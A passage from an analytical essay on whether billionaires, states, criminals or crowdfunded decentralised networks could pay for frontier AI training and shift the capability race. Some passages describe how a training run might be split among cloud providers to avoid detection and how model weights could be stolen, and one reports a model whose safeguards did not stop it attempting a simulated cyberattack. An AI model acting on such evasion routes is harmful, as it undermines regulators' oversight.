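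This reasoning fails only if the group wants something that no available model can do. It would then have to build a better model than the best open-weight ones, and perhaps better than those of the leading companies, with less money than Anthropic spends on compute in three weeks. An unusually good idea could make up for some of that gap, but a small secret organisation is unlikely to have one. The argument would also be weaker if developers stopped publishing strong models, since a group that wanted its own would have to train or steal one.

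Stealing a trained model is probably more realistic for North Korea than training its own. A copy of the weights would spare it the whole development programme, whereas stolen computing time would be hard to use unnoticed for long enough to train a model. North Korea's hackers have already broken into a company with $6 billion to protect, so AI developers can't assume their own defences would hold. But a stolen model wouldn't improve by itself, and at the current pace of AI progress the thieves would have to break in again within a year or so to keep up.

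## Pooling money and machines outside states and companies

Ordinary people together have far more money than any billionaire or criminal group, but most could spare only a little. They could pool cash to rent a single cluster, or pool computers and link them over the internet. Savers already help pay for AI through the banks, insurers and funds that lend to developers. They do this for a return and don't choose what the developers train, so a group that wants its own model has to organise itself.

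### Renting a cluster together

A million people giving $1,000 each would raise $1 billion. Renting the chips for one final training run like Grok 4's would cost $0.8 billion to $1.0 billion, depending on the rental price, leaving little or nothing for experiments or staff. Paying for the research compute of a whole programme on that scale would take 3.5 million to 8.4 million such donors.

Most donors give much less than $1,000. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, raises about $170 million a year from roughly eight million people, or a little over $20 each. At that rate, raising $1 billion would take nearly 50 million donors. By contrast, Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign and allied party committees raised more than $1 billion in under three months, some of it from wealthy donors. So a large group of people can quickly raise enough money for a training run if they care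 enough, but no AI project seems to have attracted similar support.

Crowdfunding for products has raised less, or taken much longer. A desktop printer from eufyMake set a Kickstarter record in 2025 with about $47 million, which is 6% of the cost of the Grok 4 run. Players of the video game *Star Citizen* had paid its developer more than $800 million by 2025, almost exactly the cost of the run, but that took about 13 years and the game was still unfinished. A campaign for a frontier model couldn't take that long, because the cost of a frontier run rises 14-fold in three years even at the lower of the growth rates discussed earlier.

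Token sales have raised the largest sums. A token is a digital unit recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and most buyers hope to resell it at a profit. The software company Block.one raised about $4.1 billion in the year to June 2018 by selling tokens for a new blockchain called EOS. That would cover the low end of the cost range for the research compute of a programme like Grok 4's. But the buyers had no control over the money, and Block.one put much of its wealth into bitcoin and later into a cryptocurrency exchange. The EOS token lost more than 90% of its peak value. In 2021 the network's operators voted to stop giving Block.one more tokens, but they couldn't recover the $4.1 billion.

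Telegram, the messaging company, raised $1.7 billion for its own blockchain in 2018, mostly from rich investors and funds. American regulators sued, arguing that it had sold securities without registering them, and in 2020 it agreed to return $1.2 billion and pay a penalty of $18.5 million. An AI project that promised its backers a profit would face the same laws. American companies can raise at most $5 million a year by selling shares through crowdfunding sites, enough to rent the chips for about half a day of Grok 4's training run.

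Raising money publicly also weakens a group's bargaining position. In November 2021 about 17,000 people pooled $47 million in cryptocurrency within a week to bid for an early printed copy of the US Constitution. They lost to the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin, who paid $43 million. The group had to hold some money back for insurance and storage, and anyone could look up its balance, so rival bidders could estimate its highest possible bid. A crowd trying to rent 167,000 chips would have the same problem with cloud companies.

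One rich donor can often provide more compute than a crowd. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces a gift of compute from the family foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Marin is a laboratory that publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it works. Its new model uses only 23 billion of its 535 billion weights for each token. Marin planned to train it on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December, which takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would cost about $4 million at the rent and utilisation assumed for Grok 4. The run uses a two-hundredth of Grok 4's compute, but about five times as much as the largest run over the internet described below.

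### Why home connections are too slow

In decentralised training, many separate owners train one model over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes this from one company linking several of its own data centres, which leading developers already do. A company can lay fibre-optic cable between its sites, but a volunteer has to use their home internet connection.

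Ordinary training requires every copy of the model to exchange its proposed changes after each batch of text. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long this would take for a model like DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. A typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits a second. If each change takes 32 bits and every machine has to send and receive a full set, one exchange takes:

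2 × 6.71 × 10¹¹ × 32 ÷ (6 × 10⁷) ≈ 7.2 × 10⁵ seconds, or about 8 days

DeepSeek V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, which means around 235,000 exchanges at one per batch. The run would take more than 5,000 years, nearly all of it spent waiting for data.

**Synchronising less often** is the simplest remedy. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, every participant starts with the same weights, trains alone for many steps and then sends only the overall change in its weights. The group averages these changes, updates the shared model and starts again. With 500 steps between exchanges, participants send 500 times less data, and the resulting model is only slightly worse.

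The copies drift apart between exchanges, however, and training becomes less efficient as the number of participants grows. Going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a network of 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model. At rental prices, a training run like Grok 4's would then cost $4.8 billion. These estimates extrapolate far beyond any test so far.

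**Compressing the updates** reduces the traffic further. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided each update into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest from each block. They used 2 bits for each value and 12 bits to record its position. Compared with sending every value at 32 bits, the saving is:

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

An update shrank from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Each machine kept a record of what it had left out and added most of it to later updates, so small changes were still sent once they had built up. The participants also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps. Together the two methods cut the traffic more than 4,000-fold.

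**Splitting the model** helps people whose machines are too small to hold all of it. Each computer stores a few of the model's layers, runs them and passes the result to the next. This works better for larger models, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the data passed on but quadruples the arithmetic, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting. Several machines need to hold each part, since one missing part would stop the calculation.

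Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread out than pretraining. Much of the work is generating answers, which separate machines can do for a while with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, using more than 800 machines to generate answers. Those machines did about four times as much computing as the ones that updated the weights.

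Researchers disagree about how far these methods can go. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Ege Erdil calls frontier training on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible, because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Epoch AI is more optimistic. It estimates that better compression and scheduling would have allowed Prime Intellect's earlier model INTELLECT-1 to be about 16 times larger with the same connections. A model that size would justify roughly 256 times the compute, or about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is only 3% of the compute used for Grok 4. Training across several small data centres might be possible, according to Transformer, and the most successful runs so far have used machines of that kind.

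### The main runs

The table compares the largest public runs, using the rule of thumb of six operations for each weight and token.

| Run | Developer and date | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 times as much |
| Consilience | Nous Research, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times as much |
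| Node0 | Pluralis, September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 300,000 times as much |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,100 times as much |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis, May 2026 | 8 billion | 532 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 20,000 times as much |
| Pluralis-13B | Pluralis, September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 100,000 times as much |

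Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that pooling can work. Anyone with the right hardware could join without permission, and at least 70 participants did during the run. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. INTELLECT-1 had scored 32.7%, and an early version of Consilience got 24.2%, slightly worse than guessing.

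Contributors were small data centres or people renting from them, and each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars. An average of 17 contributed to each update, with a limit of 20. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, puts the total at perhaps 160 chips, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a frontier model. Renting H100s for the whole calculation would cost about $0.8 million.

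Pluralis has come closest to the original idea of linking people's home computers. Its Node0 run used more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards, according to the company. Its later runs, described in Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, mix home machines with rented ones. At one point during the 8-billion-weight run, the company's dashboard showed Pluralis itself operating 92% of the computing power. The whole network had the peak speed of about 29 H100s, so outside contributors supplied the equivalent of two or three.

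Two of the pioneers have moved partly away from pooled pretraining. After the Consilience run, Nous Research said in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it would now concentrate on quality. It used its network to further train a 36-billion-weight model from ByteDance and released the result as Hermes 4.3. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 in a conventional cluster. It now sells a platform on which other companies adapt existing models, and raised $130 million in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026).

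Investors have so far paid for much of this work. Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million of venture capital in the leading start-ups by mid-2025. Prime Intellect's new funding brings the total to $275 million, about a third of the cost of the Grok 4 run.

A new kind of pooled training appeared in the summer of 2026. *Teutonic-I 10B*, from dendriteholdings, describes a 70-day contest in which competitors took the current best model, trained it further on their own machines and submitted the result. A submission replaced the current best model only if it predicted unseen text better by a clear margin, which happened 203 times in 2,163 attempts. Competitors did not have to exchange updates during training, so slow connections hardly mattered. The final model has only 8.6 billion weights but averaged 62% on 11 tests, compared with 58% for Covenant-72B.

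In this kind of contest, however, the losing attempts add nothing to the model, and each competitor must be able to train the whole model alone. The contest's founder had been much more ambitious in the spring, when he wrote, "We are going to train 1 Trillion," according to TAO Daily, a site that covers the network. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that another team on the same network has since demonstrated training a 176-billion-weight model across four machines connected over the internet. The demonstration was a useful test of the method but did not come close to producing a finished model.

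### Could the pools catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the frontier. They had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year:

4ᵗ = 1,000, so t = ln 1,000 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch AI estimates that the networks would take five and a half years to catch up, which would fit a gap of about 2,000 times. It puts the largest decentralised runs at 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 800 to 8,000 times as much. On either figure, the networks would catch up around 2031.

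The 2026 runs are already behind this schedule. Twentyfold growth from the top of Epoch AI's range would have produced a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026. Covenant-72B used a twenty-fifth of that, and its successors used less. If frontier compute has stayed on trend, the gap between frontier and decentralised runs has widened to a factor of about 5,000. Brukhman (2026), in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, argues that decentralised networks are closing the gap faster than the United States or China. That was a reasonable conclusion from growth rates up to 2025, but the public runs since then don't support it. Brukhman's firm, CoinFund, has invested in Prime Intellect.

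Epoch AI doubts that fast growth will last because the networks would have to find so many more machines. One guide is Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate proteins. During the pandemic in 2020 it briefly became faster than the world's 500 largest supercomputers combined, at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Running at that speed for 100 days would give:

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

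That is about as much as GPT-4 needed, and a twenty-fourth of Grok 4's total. The estimate is generous because Folding@home reached its peak when millions of people were stuck at home and wanted to help find treatments for COVID, and because its simulations split into separate jobs that rarely need to communicate. If a training run ran at 35% of that speed, the total would be 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Bitcoin suggests a much higher limit, because its contributors earn money. They run specialised machines that compete to solve puzzles, and the network pays the winners in new coins. Epoch AI estimated that the network's equipment cost about $30 billion, by multiplying the network's speed by the equipment cost per unit of speed. Bitcoin machines can't train AI models, but the same money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI data centre, or 0.8 gigawatts at the later price of $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch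 AI thinks a gigawatt site could perform a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the compute used to train Grok 4.

From these two examples, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that the current pace could last three to six years. But at 20-fold growth a year, they would reach even the 5,000-fold limit in less than three years. If frontier runs stayed on their own trend, they would by then be almost 100 times larger than Grok 4's, and the largest decentralised run would still be at least 16 times smaller than the frontier runs.

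Bitcoin miners such as TeraWulf are already converting sites into data centres for Anthropic. A decentralised network that paid in crypto tokens would have to outbid Anthropic for the same power connections.

### Who decides and who owns the model

Covenant-72B's developers announced its results in March 2026. The training run had used Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in a token called TAO for work on AI. On 9 April, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor, saying that co-founder Jacob Steeves controlled a network that was supposed to have no single owner, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare accused Steeves of cutting off the company's token payments and selling tokens to put pressure on it. Steeves said he could not stop payments by himself and had sold a small holding because Covenant's projects weren't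 running.

The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* reports that TAO fell by about a quarter that evening and the token tied to Covenant's training project lost 63% in a day. Anyone who had been paid in the project's tokens and kept them lost most of those earnings because of a dispute between two people. Steeves later helped create the Teutonic contest on the part of the network that Covenant had left.

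Software can take over some of the decisions. Nous Research coordinates its training runs through a smart contract, a program that a blockchain executes automatically, according to its *Democratizing AI*. It can track who is taking part and when a round has finished. People still have to choose the data, the size of the model and what to do if training goes wrong. A million donors would disagree about those choices, and about whether the finished model should refuse dangerous requests.

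Advocates want contributors to own the models they help train. Prime Intellect promised in 2024 that people who supplied compute, money or code would share in the models' "ownership and benefits" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) proposes a publicly owned competitor to the few companies that dominate AI. Long, who founded Pluralis, expects that without one, those companies will capture most of the value, because users can easily switch to whichever model is best. Kryś and colleagues add that people might let a shared model learn from private data that they would never give to a large company.

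Long also argues that home computers could be cheap to use because they need no special cooling, which makes up about 40% of a data centre's operating costs. But running costs are only about a tenth of the yearly cost of a gigawatt AI site, so this would save around 4% of the total. The better argument is that a shared model can be worth having without outperforming the most advanced models. In *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, a report for the Decentralization Research Center, Vance-Law and Bligen (2026) find that the alternatives to concentrated AI don't depend on matching it. A model that its users control could suit a hospital or a school even if it were two years old.

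### Free-riding

Shared ownership conflicts with the usual plan to publish the weights. If anyone can download the finished model, people get the same benefit whether they contribute or not. A $1,000 gift to a $1 billion run increases its compute by a millionth, which lowers the model's loss by five millionths of one percent under the early scaling law with an exponent of 0.05. Nobody would notice the difference, so a donor needs a reason to give other than getting a better model, such as principle or a wish to belong to the project.

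Kickstarter deals with part of this problem by charging backers only if a campaign reaches its target. Backers don't lose money on a failed campaign, but people can still hold back and hope that others will pay. The economist Alexander Tabarrok has proposed that organisers also pay a bonus to everyone who pledged if a campaign fails. Backers would then gain even from a failed campaign, but somebody would have to guarantee the bonuses. With a 5% bonus, a campaign that just missed a $1 billion target would owe almost $50 million.

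The group could instead keep the weights private and charge for access. Splitting the model between machines might make this possible, since no contributor would need a complete copy. But the project would then be much like a company with a million shareholders, and would need paying customers.

People who contribute machines can also cheat, by copying someone else's work or sending nonsense to collect the reward. Covenant's system tested whether each update made the model better at predicting text. It also assigned each participant specific text to train on. If an update helped more with other text than with the assigned text, the participant had probably skipped the work, so the system gave them a negative score. To stop anyone from dominating the average, the system scaled each update to a typical size. In an average round, about 24 participants sent updates and the system used 17. It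 could use at most 20 per round, so it sometimes left out honest work too.

### Groups that cannot trust each other

Legal groups can at least sign contracts and sue a treasurer who disappears with the money, but criminals can't. Eight people as rich as LockBit's leader could together have paid for a run like Grok 4's, but one would have had to hold the money and another would probably have had to rent the machines. Any of them could have stolen the funds, sold the finished weights or gone to the police in exchange for a lighter sentence.

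Ransomware gangs struggle to share much smaller sums. In March 2024, after the American company Change Healthcare reportedly paid a $22 million ransom, a hacker complained that the leaders of the BlackCat gang had kept all of it. The leaders posted a fake notice that police had seized their website, and disappeared. Partners in a training project would have to trust each other for months with more than 35 times as much money.

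Covenant's checks make this argument a little weaker, because they let strangers combine their work without trusting one another. Criminals could use the same method and have a smart contract release money in stages. But the checks only confirm that an update improves the model, and can't stop a member from keeping a copy of the weights or informing on the group. A gang or sect with a single leader, like Aum Shinrikyo, avoids much of this problem because the leader already controls the money.

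### Could anyone halt such a run?

Kryś and colleagues worry that no one could shut down a fully decentralised run. The machines in a peer-to-peer network coordinate directly with one another, so if one drops out, the others reorganise and continue, and a replacement can get what it needs from its neighbours. A government that considered the model dangerous might have no company to order to stop and no building to disconnect. The same network might later run the model too, in which case authorities might also be unable to put pressure on data centres, as they can when people run an ordinary open-weight model on a large scale.

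No training network had reached that point when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025. Covenant-72B could have been stopped quite easily, because its participants exchanged updates through storage from Cloudflare, a large American internet company, and a validator chose which updates to use. It also had only about 20 contributors at a time. According to Transformer, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think only around a dozen companies own enough data centres for a frontier run, even one spread across many sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases.

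Smaller runs would be harder to supervise. Kryś and colleagues point out that someone could divide a run among several cloud providers so that none sees all of it, and could delay the exchanges between the parts to disguise the pattern. The providers would have to share information to notice this. Covenant-72B used a twentieth of the compute at which the European Union's rules for the largest models start to apply. A network with Folding@home's peak speed could pass that threshold in about seven weeks, and if it had no central organiser, regulators might not know whom to hold responsible.

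## Whether a smaller funder could alter a capability race

A funder doesn't have to overtake OpenAI or Anthropic to affect what they do. A smaller project might still make leading developers or their governments hurry, or convince them that slowing down would be unsafe. The argument that outside money could do this has four premises:

1. An outsider can raise the money for a large training run.
2. It can turn that money into usable compute.
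3. That compute is enough to reach a capability near the frontier.
4. The leaders change course in response.

About 250 billionaires and at least twenty governments could raise the money for a training run the size of Grok 4's, but getting the compute is harder. A respectable company in a friendly country could plausibly rent enough chips by late 2027, but North Korea or a network of volunteers probably couldn't. Almost nobody except the leading companies and the American and Chinese governments could arrange a run at the 2027 frontier.

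Whether a smaller run could still come close to the frontier depends on how quickly training gets cheaper, and for whom.

### What cheaper training does

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper to reach, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the developers with the most money can reach higher performance than before. Both effects come from chips that do more calculation per dollar and algorithms that need less calculation.

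Training costs have fallen very quickly in the cases that Pilz and colleagues cite. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

Suppose that costs keep falling tenfold every two years, as in the GPT-3 example, and that some capability costs $1 billion to train today. The time until it costs $10 million is:

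2 × log₁₀($1 billion ÷ $10 million) = 4 years

The table compares that price with the cost of a leader's largest run, starting from the same $1 billion and using the two growth rates from earlier sections.

| Years from now | Price of today's $1 billion capability | Leader's largest run, growing 2.4-fold a year | Leader's largest run, growing 3.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
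| 2 | $100 million | $5.8 billion | $12 billion |
| 4 | $10 million | $33 billion | $150 billion |

A leader's dollar also goes a hundred times further after four years, so the leader's run would be worth 3,300 times today's $1 billion run at the slower growth rate and 15,000 times at the faster rate. The small funder would have reached the capability that the leader had four years earlier. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Four more years at that pace would add 56 points, more than twice the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

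For simplicity, Pilz and colleagues assume that each actor spends the same amount every year, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. In practice, the leaders increase their spending and keep some methods secret, which puts smaller funders further behind. But anyone can download an open-weight model, which helps smaller funders a great deal.

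The value of reaching a capability late also depends on the task. Once a program reads handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, a better one is hardly worth paying for, and followers catch up. But in stock trading, a slightly better model can win most of the money. Military planners may see AI as a similar contest, so a four-year-old capability might not impress them much.

The cost of using a model is separate from the cost of training one, and it has fallen faster. Epoch AI finds that the price of using a model with a given level of ability falls about 13-fold a year, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold for frontier models. Those prices also reflect competition between sellers, so we can't infer from them how quickly training gets cheaper. They matter to someone who wants to use a capability without training a model.

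### How close the cheaper laboratories are

Open-weight models are the best test of how close a smaller budget can get to the frontier, because many of the strongest come from Chinese companies with less money and fewer good chips than their American rivals. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index built for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

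Government testers have mostly found longer gaps. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 in the spring and a newer Chinese model in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at cyberattack skills, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Who measured it | What they compared with the frontier | Gap |
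|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on the same day | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, cyberattack skills only | 4 to 7 months |

The shortest estimates probably understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't easily train for. GLM-5.2 fits this pattern. CAISI found that it scored 91% on a public set of hard science questions, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test that involved rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Raschka notes that leading companies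 may also have reached a given score earlier with unreleased models.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open-weight models have caught up somewhat in cyberattack skills. But on Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 130 days in 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

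A gap of three to eight months is still small given the difference in spending. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the rent and utilisation used for Grok 4, that run would cost about $9 million. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index and Grok 4 scored 147, so a run costing about a ninetieth as much matched Grok 4 within seven months. In the worked example, by contrast, a hundredfold fall in cost takes four years.

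Grok 4 is an unusually easy model to beat, however. GPT-5 came out a month later, scored 150 and probably used about an eighth of Grok 4's compute. Epoch AI calls its estimates for both models speculative. Kimi K2.5 cost about one-eleventh as much as GPT-5 and was slightly worse. The $9 million also excludes all the research before the final run, so a funder with that sum and no laboratory could not have produced Kimi K2.5.

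Money isn't everything, either. Amazon is far richer than Moonshot, and its best open-weight model is three months further behind.

### How much depends on copying

The worked example can also predict how far behind a smaller laboratory should be. If costs fall 3.2-fold a year and leaders' spending grows 3.5-fold, the training that their money buys grows about 11-fold a year. A laboratory whose budget grows just as fast but is only a tenth as large should then be about a year behind:

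ln 10 ÷ ln 11 ≈ 1 year

Z.ai spent about a 23rd as much on research compute as OpenAI in roughly the same period, which implies a gap of about 16 months. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out a year later and was only six months behind. Z.ai may have increased its budget faster than OpenAI did, and training costs may fall faster than the GPT-3 example suggests. The gap is probably also smaller because Z.ai and its Chinese rivals can learn from the leaders.

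The most direct method is distillation, in which developers collect a strong model's answers and use them to train a weaker one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and produced 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. A developer pays for each difficult answer once and can then reuse it.

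An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its account, since Washington wants to restrict distillation and the developers want credit for their work.

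The technical evidence of distillation is suggestive but weak. Denain and Wu mention that an earlier Z.ai model often identified itself as Claude, though it could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind at cyberattacks. That would make sense because the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, which would leave a competitor fewer such answers to copy.

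Distillation probably explains some of the small gap, perhaps a lot of it, but it can't explain all of it. Ten thousand examples can teach a model a skill or a style of reasoning, but the developer needs a strong model to train on them.

A new funder's laboratory can follow the leaders cheaply by copying them, but it will struggle to take the lead this way because it needs somebody ahead of it to copy. The leaders can also make copying harder by limiting access to their best models. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

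### A rival at the frontier

An outsider would affect the race most clearly by building a model as good as the leaders', but that is also by far the most expensive way to do it. Anthropic is spending money on compute at a rate of about $40 billion a year. xAI raised roughly $37 billion from share sales alone and still rented much of its capacity to Anthropic.

Moonshot is the best evidence that a company with less money can compete. Its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of website coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a wider comparison of text answers, and cost 40% less to use.

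But Moonshot already had an experienced team and several earlier models. A newcomer with $5 billion would need time to acquire both, while the leaders kept improving. This route is probably open only to a large state, an established technology company or a founder as rich as Musk.

### More money for an existing laboratory

An outsider can skip those years by backing a laboratory that already has the staff, as the Gulf funds have done. For today's leaders, though, the extra money makes little difference. A gift of $1 billion would raise Anthropic's yearly compute budget by 2.5%. That budget is growing fourfold a year, so Anthropic would reach the same level about a week later without the gift. Even $10 billion would put it only about two months ahead, if it could get the chips.

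The same money can matter a great deal to a young laboratory. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic, roughly 70% of everything the company had raised by then. A jury later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of defrauding its customers. So one individual used partly stolen money to fund much of the early work of a company that now leads the field. Without him, Anthropic might have found other investors, since Google and Amazon backed it the following year, but it would probably have grown more slowly until then.

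Picking the right laboratory is difficult, because most start-ups that raised large sums in those years did not become leading developers like Anthropic. A funder could have more influence in a downturn, when a struggling developer might accept conditions that Anthropic would now refuse.

### A dangerous capability at a fixed threshold

Some capabilities are dangerous even when much better models exist. A model that can break into a hospital's network is still a threat to the hospital if a laboratory in San Francisco has a stronger one. In such cases the access effect alone is enough to create the danger, even if the smaller funder never catches up with the leaders.

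There is good evidence that such capabilities spread quickly. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders and a deliberate entry point, so a well-protected company would be much harder to attack.

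Running such a model is very cheap. AISI estimates that one long attempt on the same network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Puri (*Small models, big threats*, 2026) compared more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then simulated fraud, disinformation and voice-cloning campaigns, and found that ten older Nvidia chips, costing a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle all of them. The simulation assumed that small models are good enough for the work, which Puri concedes nobody has fully proved.

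Outside money for training adds little while the main developers publish their weights, because the capabilities spread anyway. If those developers stopped publishing, somebody with $100 million and a capable team could matter a good deal by training a model a year or two behind the frontier and giving it away.

A smaller funder would affect the race mainly through governments. Pilz and colleagues argue that leading developers could use their better models and larger supply of compute to defend against weaker models, except where attacking is much easier than defending. A government that depended on this defence would want its developers to stay well ahead, and might be reluctant to let them slow down.

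### A project that others believe in

Leaders respond to what they believe about a rival, sometimes before anyone has measured what it can do. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google was much richer, but its managers declared a "code red" and released their own chatbot within four months. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that his company would bring some releases forward. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for R1's underlying model at about $5.6 million.

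Reactions to Kimi K3 also came before the test results. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, and that in May Anthropic's chief executive had used the same range for the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Within a week of the release, Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads. The next day, the British and American testers reported that the model was well behind the frontier at cyberattacks.

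In all three cases people could try a real model. The closest precedent for the effect of a rumour alone is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, but President Kennedy had already expanded the American missile programme.

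A small private funder would find it hard to cause that much alarm. Analysts can count large data centres from satellite images, and a secretive laboratory with few chips doesn't look like an urgent threat. Safe Superintelligence has a famous founder, billions of dollars and no published results, yet OpenAI and Google have shown no public sign of changing their plans in response. The leaders are already racing one another. A rumour would probably matter most during a debate about slowing down, because opponents could use it as an argument.

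Cheap projects are most likely to affect the race by releasing a surprising model. DeepSeek did this with a model whose final training run cost less than a hundredth as much as Grok 4's, but it had a strong research team and far more computing equipment than that sum would buy.

### How leading states might respond

The United States has mostly responded to Chinese competition with chip restrictions and complaints about distillation. AsiaOne reports that American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, and that their Chinese counterparts defended it as a standard technique and made no firm commitments. In September the United States publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling its models on an industrial scale. A small funder in a friendly country would be easier to stop, because that country's government could order the funder's cloud provider to cut it off.

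Leading states could also slow down, if they thought they could do so safely. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the important gap between American and Chinese models is the one that would exist after American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. The second part would shrink if American companies produced less to copy.

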